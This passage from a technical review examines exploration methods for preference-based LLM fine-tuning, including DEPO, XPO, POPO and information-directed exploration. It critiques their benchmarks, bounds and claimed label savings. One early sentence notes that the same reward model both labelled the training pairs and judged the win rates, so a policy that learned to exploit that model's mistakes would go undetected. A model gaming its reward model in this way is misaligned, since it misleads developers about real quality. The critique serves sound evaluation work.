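| POPO | 40.1 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 73.2 | 92.4 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 78.4 | 63.2 | 74.1 | 92.8 |

Passive online DPO gained 25.9 points on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, and the best bonus added another 5.4, well beyond the reported error of about 0.6. On the two win rates, DEPO beat online DPO by only 1.6 points. The reward model that labelled the training pairs also decided these win rates, so they can't show whether a policy has learned to exploit that model's mistakes.

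The bonuses made no detectable difference on several tests. The error bars of all four methods overlap on MMLU, TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods) and MT-bench (another test of chat quality). On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the starting model scored 32.4, DEPO scored 32.5, and online DPO, XPO and POPO scored slightly below the starting model.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model, running its programs and preferring the one that passed more tests. DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems, 18.8% of the medium ones and 9.7% of the hard ones, compared with 57.6%, 14.5% and 8.7% for online DPO. XPO and POPO improved on online DPO by less than one point at every level. These figures have no error bars, but they are still informative because the labels don't depend on another model's judgments. However, such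 labels hardly fit the Bradley-Terry model, since the better program wins every time.

Li and colleagues tested their General Exploratory Bonus in a similar way. They report that its three variants generally beat passive iterative DPO under several kinds of penalty, and that the best variant beat earlier bonus methods, including XPO and VPO. They also found that training with the bonus produced more responses that the starting model rarely gives. This is better evidence of exploration than a benchmark score, but labeling a rare response is not necessarily informative.

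### Does DEPO's gain come from exploration?

DEPO measures uncertainty much as PbPO does. It averages a frozen model's internal representation over the tokens of each response, reduces the result to 512 numbers, and keeps a covariance matrix of the differences between compared responses. But it uses the matrix only in the training objective, not to choose pairs. By default, it samples both responses from the current policy, as in passive exploration.

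For each past pair, that objective includes α times

σ(β log(π(y′|x)/π₀(y′|x)) + b),

where y′ is one of the two responses and b is the pair's uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues scale b so that its typical value is 0.02. A shift of 0.02 inside the logistic function changes the strength of the term's pull on the policy by at most about 2%, so for a typical pair the objective would be almost the same without any measure of uncertainty (own calculation).

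The term, as printed, also rewards the policy for making a sampled response more probable, whereas XPO's bonus does the opposite. Keeping the probability of sampled responses from falling could improve DPO for reasons unrelated to exploration, and a run with b = 0 would show how much the uncertainty contributes (own argument).

Zhang and colleagues offer direct evidence that DEPO's pairs cover the feature space more evenly than online DPO's, but two of their reported measurements are inconsistent. The first, the effective dimension divided by 512, equals 1 when all directions are equally covered, and it rises from 0.73 for online DPO to 0.81 for DEPO. The second, the share of the matrix's total in the ten most covered directions, falls from 69% to 59%. With shares that large, the first measure could not exceed about 0.04 for online DPO and 0.06 for DEPO (own calculation from their definitions).

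Their regret bound has a similar problem. It is meant to improve on the usual d√K when comparisons cover the feature space well. Its exploration term is of order √(dK/γ), apart from a factor exponential in the reward range and a smaller term. Here γ is the minimum, over all directions, of what an average comparison adds to the covariance matrix. Feature differences have length at most 1 in their setting, so an average comparison adds at most 1 in total across the d directions, and γ is at most 1/d. The new term is therefore never smaller than d√K, except possibly in its logarithms (own derivation).

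The results depended heavily on the weight α. DEPO's win rates on familiar prompts and AlpacaEval prompts were 72.4 and 89.6 at twice the default weight, and 72.2 and 90.2 at a tenth of it. All four are below online DPO. The results at the smaller weight are strange because DEPO turns into online DPO as α approaches zero, so one would expect them to fall between online DPO and DEPO at the default weight. Average rewards show the same pattern. Either the error bars understate how much results vary between runs, or these runs differed from the main ones in some other way, and in both cases a lead of 1.6 points is weak evidence.

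The choice of pairs had a clearer effect. When Zhang and colleagues paired responses from the previous round's policy with responses from the starting model, instead of taking both from the current policy, the final average reward on AlpacaEval prompts fell from 0.21 to −2.63. The win rate fell only from 92.5 to 91.7. They suggest that responses from the starting model are too easy to beat, which is the weakness Li and Yan had identified in theory. The XPO in this comparison also differs slightly from the algorithm that Xie and colleagues analysed, which takes one response from the starting model.

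### Fewer labels at a larger scale

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how many labels guided exploration saves, which none of the results so far do. The group works at Google DeepMind and includes Benjamin Van Roy, a longtime researcher on exploration. They used a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and up to 200,000 labels. Their main result is that an online learner with guided exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000.

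The labels came from a reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, that Google had trained on real human feedback. It scored each response, and a random draw decided the winner, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The prompts covered writing, coding, summarization, mathematics and other subjects. The measure of success was the average probability that the same simulated annotator would prefer the trained model's response to the starting model's, on 1,000 prompts not used in training.

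Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

- Offline RLHF gathers all comparisons from the starting model.
- Periodic RLHF gathers 25,600 comparisons, retrains the reward model and the policy, and repeats.
- Online RLHF updates both after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, it samples 16 responses and sends a random two to the annotator.
- Information-directed exploration is the same as online RLHF, except that it chooses the two responses by their uncertainty.

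The last procedure measures uncertainty by adding 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which makes its own estimate of the reward. For each of the 120 pairs among the 16 responses, the learner calculates the variance of the 100 predicted preference probabilities, and it picks the pair with the highest variance. The networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

In one example of this selection, the prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair could give the reward model almost no information about the right answer.

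Unlike PbPO's enhancer, the rule scores actual pairs of responses, so opposite differences can't cancel. It also measures uncertainty in the preference probability rather than in the features, so it avoids pairs with an obvious winner. Suppose the learner has the same small uncertainty about the reward difference in two pairs, but expects a difference of 0 in one and 4 in the other. The variance of the predicted probability is then about 200 times as large for the first pair (own calculation). PbPO's score would be the same for both pairs if their features were equally unusual.

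The rule can choose only among 16 responses from the current policy, so it doesn't help find good responses that the policy almost never generates. Passive exploration provably fails in this case.

### How much of the tenfold saving is due to exploration?

The tenfold figure compares information-directed exploration with offline RLHF. The two differ in several ways, including the source of the responses and the use of an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues add to the signal for each policy update. Without the nudge, the online learner's win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. The usual remedies, a lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint, gave worse results.

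The fair test of exploration is the comparison with online RLHF, which also uses the nudge and samples the same number of responses but picks its pairs at random. Information-directed exploration did better, and the two procedures differ in little else. Information-directed exploration also used a slightly larger network to calculate rewards, but that change didn't help the other procedures. Asghari and colleagues show the advantage only as a gap between curves and don't say how many labels it saved, so it is unclear how much of the tenfold saving comes from exploration. They say earlier work on active exploration achieved savings of two to five times, with a narrower range of prompts.

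They also found that online learners without a separate reward model were not competitive in their tests. XPO, POPO and DEPO all build on DPO, which has no separate reward model. A developer with few labels may therefore do better to replace online DPO than to improve it with a bonus.

Saving labels requires more computation. Each update of online RLHF uses 64 labelled prompts and another 64 unlabelled ones, with 16 responses to each, so the learner generates 32 responses for every label (own calculation). The extra computation is probably worthwhile when people supply the labels, but it may not be when another language model supplies them cheaply.

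Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline RLHF, a thousandfold reduction. They fitted their curves to at most 200,000 labels, so this projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the range of the data. Their formula assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison and differ only in how quickly they get there. Offline RLHF might well level off before that, because its comparisons all come from the starting model, and then no number of offline labels would match the online learner. The online curve could flatten too. The thousandfold reduction therefore depends almost entirely on the chosen formula, unlike the tenfold reduction, which was measured.

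The simulated annotator also follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with fixed preferences. Real annotators get tired, disagree with one another and may find the most uncertain pairs the hardest to judge. If their labels on those pairs are noisier than the model predicts, a rule that selects such pairs will save fewer labels than it did in the simulation.
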